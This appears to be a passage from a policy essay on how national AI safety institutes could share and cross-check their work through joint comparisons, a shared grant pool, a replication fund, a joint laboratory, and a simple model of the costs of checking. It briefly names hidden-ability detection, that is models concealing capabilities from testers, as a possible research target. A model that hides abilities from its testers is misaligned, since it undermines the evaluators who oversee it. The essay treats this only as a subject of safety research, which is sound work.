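Once a year, the members could choose a precise question and a model that anyone can download, so that no company can change it during the exercise. Each institute would answer the question by its own method and send a sealed result to a coordinator, who would publish all the results under the institutes' names, as measurement laboratories do in their key comparisons. If an institute's result was far from the others, its partners would stop relying on its tests in that subject until it had found the reason.

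The Network has held three joint exercises, and its first joint guide should make evaluations easier to compare, according to AISI. In February 2026 the members agreed that report templates help evaluators describe their methods, but they couldn't agree how flexible a template should be, which AISI lists as an open question. They also agreed that results need estimates of uncertainty, which key comparisons depend on too.

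The comparison should take less work with practice, since much of the effort in the 2024 pilot went into reconciling code and logs that the teams had never planned to share. But an institute could do well every year on an old public model and still miss something in a new one three weeks before its release. It might also take more care over the comparison than over its everyday work. The coordinator could check for this by asking each institute for the logs of one ordinary test, chosen at random.

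### A shared grant pool

The Alignment Project, the international research fund that AISI runs, is the most complete of the five designs. By February 2026 it had grown from just over £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Microsoft and Australia's new institute had also joined.

AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries in the first round, scored them all and shortlisted 101. It helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects won funding, spread across eight countries according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The 2025 grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and AISI also offers computing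 power and advice from its own researchers.

The projects start from very different ideas, so if one fails, the others are no less likely to work. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. A Stanford team is working on a training method with more predictable results.

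They aren't quite parallel approaches, though, because they don't address the same narrow problem, so nobody will be able to compare their results. To make comparison possible, the funders would have to set one problem, such as detecting abilities that a model hides from its testers, and fund three or four methods of solving it.

A small member can take part for little money. CIFAR, which runs the Canadian institute's research programme, is funding four projects as part of the Alignment Project, at $165,000 for one year with a possible second.

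The pool's main weakness is still its single selection process. The same AISI team also advises applicants and grant holders, which may improve the projects but could make them more alike. Each funder could guard against this by keeping some money for proposals that the panel turned down.

### A fund that pays for repeats

Several members could also pay into a fund that only commissions replications. Its staff would list findings that someone is about to rely on and invite bids from teams with no stake in the answer. The fund would pay the same fee and publish the result whatever it was. This would give Romero's dedicated replicators an income without creating a new institution. At the £200,000 per repeat assumed earlier, £1 million a year would pay for five.

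The Alignment Project could not easily fund repeats of other people's studies under its present rules, because AISI scores proposals partly on innovation. The simplest fix would be to set aside a fixed share of the £27 million pool for repeats, with its own criteria. Five percent would pay for six or seven.

The fund would suit published research much better than pre-release tests. Outside teams usually can't get access to an unreleased model or the secret parts of a biology test, and they could rarely finish before the release. The fund could also struggle to attract good bidders.

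### One joint laboratory

The most ambitious design puts the work in a single place. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposes an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN and ITER. Governments worried about the risks, such as those of the US and UK, would probably start it with AI companies and civil society groups, and bring in other countries later. The laboratory would sign agreements with developers for access to their models, buy a great deal of computing power and recruit leading researchers. It would publish its safety findings, but could share ownership of commercially valuable inventions among its members to give countries a reason to join.

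Ho and colleagues argued that safety research is a public good, which countries and companies tend to underfund because each benefits from what the others pay for. A joint laboratory would collect contributions for it, and its leaders could direct people to the most important questions, which would also remove most unplanned duplication.

Ho and colleagues saw two main risks in a joint laboratory. First, it could draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see how developers build the models and raise concerns on the spot. Joint appointments might help. Second, companies might hesitate to give a large international staff access to models that someone could copy. The laboratory could limit its membership and restrict what each team sees. Testers can do a lot through the ordinary interface that customers use. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need much deeper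 access, but they may not need the newest models. Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, left open whether a joint laboratory would be the best way to do the research.

Chatham House, a London think tank, added objections about time, money and politics. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped design and build CERN's main collider over a decade. Computing centres are quicker to expand, but they still need scarce chips. A safety laboratory would probably not own the most capable models, so it would depend on what companies told it, and their far greater expertise might let them dominate it. The US and China, home to most of the leading developers, are also rivals. Chatham House did see an advantage in CERN's council, where each member state has one vote and a simple majority decides, so no country can control it alone.

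Cost estimates depend on what the laboratory is for. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes spending €30–35 billion over three years, roughly a thousand times the size of the Alignment Project, to build trustworthy AI in Europe by pursuing several research approaches at once. A laboratory that only studied safety would need much less. The label "CERN for AI" causes some confusion because the European Commission has also used it for its own initiatives. Irgens and Hoos, deputy chair and chair of the board of the research network Cairne, want a pan-European centre, and in *The European Commission is playing with words* they argue that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what CERN was.

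Other critics think a laboratory would solve the wrong problem. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a LessWrong post, argues that the main obstacle to safe AI is a lack of enforcement and political will rather than a lack of research. It recommends a treaty that limits AI, followed by an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments seem to be leaning the same way. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission suggested that UN members consider a new body to set standards and verify compliance. The US, China, the UK, France and Japan did not sign. An inspectorate would still need reliable tests, which take research to develop, so this argument is stronger against an expensive laboratory than against research.

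A joint laboratory could check its own work if it employed rival teams, as CERN does with ATLAS and CMS. But both teams would rely on the same agreements for access to models, and the export controls of June 2026 could have cut off both on the same day. The laboratory would be safer with a narrower job, such as studying the internal workings of models that anyone can download, while the national institutes kept running their own release tests.

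### What checking costs

All of these designs take people away from producing new results. As a made-up example, suppose 100 researchers are split evenly across five areas, and n researchers looking for a result in an area have a 1 − e^(−n/10) chance of getting one. If all 20 researchers in an area look for results, the chance is 86 percent. If four of them check results instead, it falls to 80 percent.

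Now suppose a fifth of unchecked results are wrong. Without checkers, each area has a 69 percent chance of a correct result. With checkers who find and repair a share c of the errors, the chance is

0.80 × (1 − 0.2 × (1 − c))

This passes 69 percent once the checkers repair about a third of the errors (c ≈ 1/3), so they are worth having above that level. If fewer than about 8 percent of unchecked results are wrong, even perfect checkers can't make up for the results that four more researchers would have produced.

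The answer changes with the size of the field:

| Researchers in total | Chance of a result, nobody checking | Chance of a result, a fifth checking | Share of errors the checkers must repair | Error rate below which checking always loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 63% | 55% | 59% | 13% |
| 100 | 86% | 80% | 33% | 8% |
| 200 | 98% | 96% | 9% | 2% |

Small fields should therefore check less, because they lose more when a researcher leaves the main work. The ten-team example led to a similar conclusion about rival approaches. But the calculations assume that a wrong result is useless rather than harmful. If a wrong result does as much harm as a correct one does good, the 100 researchers need to repair only about an eighth of the errors.

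Error rates may also differ between areas. Suppose 30 percent of unchecked results are wrong in one area and 5 percent in each of the other four, and checkers repair half the errors. The community gets 3.89 correct results on average if nobody checks, 3.79 if a fifth of the staff in every area check, and 3.96 if a fifth of the staff check in the error-prone area only. So the institutes would do best to check some kinds of work heavily and others hardly at all.

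### Sorting the institutes' work

Evaluation software is the easiest work to divide, and many institutes already use AISI's Inspect. A second institute can check for bugs in Inspect by rescoring a sample of saved transcripts with separate software, which costs much less than maintaining a full alternative. Singapore could do this because it has its own toolkit.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to the tests. In November 2026 the signatories of Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, supported by shared tools and methods. If they interpret this to include using the same tasks and prompts, every institute could miss the same dangers.

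Two institutes should repeat the tests that decide a release, because a missed danger there does far more harm than a lost research result. Developers can fairly object to repeated testing. CSIS warned that proving a product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions is often prohibitively expensive for a company. Two testers are much less of a burden than ten, especially if the company gives both the same version of the model at the same time and on the same terms. The other eight members would have to accept the pair's findings as evidence, though they could still draw their own conclusions. If a company refused a second tester before release, it would struggle to stop one from buying access afterwards.

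Open research problems suit rival approaches, which the grant pool can fund. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international conference of AI scientists, sorts safety research into three kinds: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening once people use them. Grants fit the first kind best because outsiders can do much of it without special access.

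Sixty modest projects may each be too small to succeed, but a second round could give more money to the few that did best, as Scherer's calculations about parallel trials suggest. Companies may also keep their best safety methods to themselves. But some safety advances give a company little competitive advantage, and according to the Singapore document, Boeing and Airbus cooperate on safety information although they compete for sales.

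Tests in particular languages, or of risks specific to a region, should go to the institutes with the relevant skills. Staff in London are poorly placed to judge whether an answer in Kiswahili would help a fraudster in Nairobi. The members agreed in February 2026 that safeguards may work differently depending on the language and place. The objection for small institutes is that this division could leave them translating and marking while larger ones choose the tasks, run the models and write the conclusions. CSIS would give members influence in proportion to what they contribute, which would mostly favour the richer ones.

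Fort (2024) explains in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that small groups of like-minded countries can set standards quickly and expertly, but other countries may not see the results as legitimate. Groups open to every country are more likely to be seen as legitimate but tend to be slower and less expert. A sensible compromise would let the larger institutes lead urgent release tests and give every member an equal vote on the general rules, as CERN does.

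Small institutes would also need full control of the tests they lead. Kenya's institute, for instance, would write the Kiswahili tasks, run the models on its own account and sign the report. It would need money for computing and perhaps a year of help from Singapore, whose platform it used in 2025. A university in Tanzania could then re-mark a sample of the answers, so that the result didn't depend on one team's judgement.
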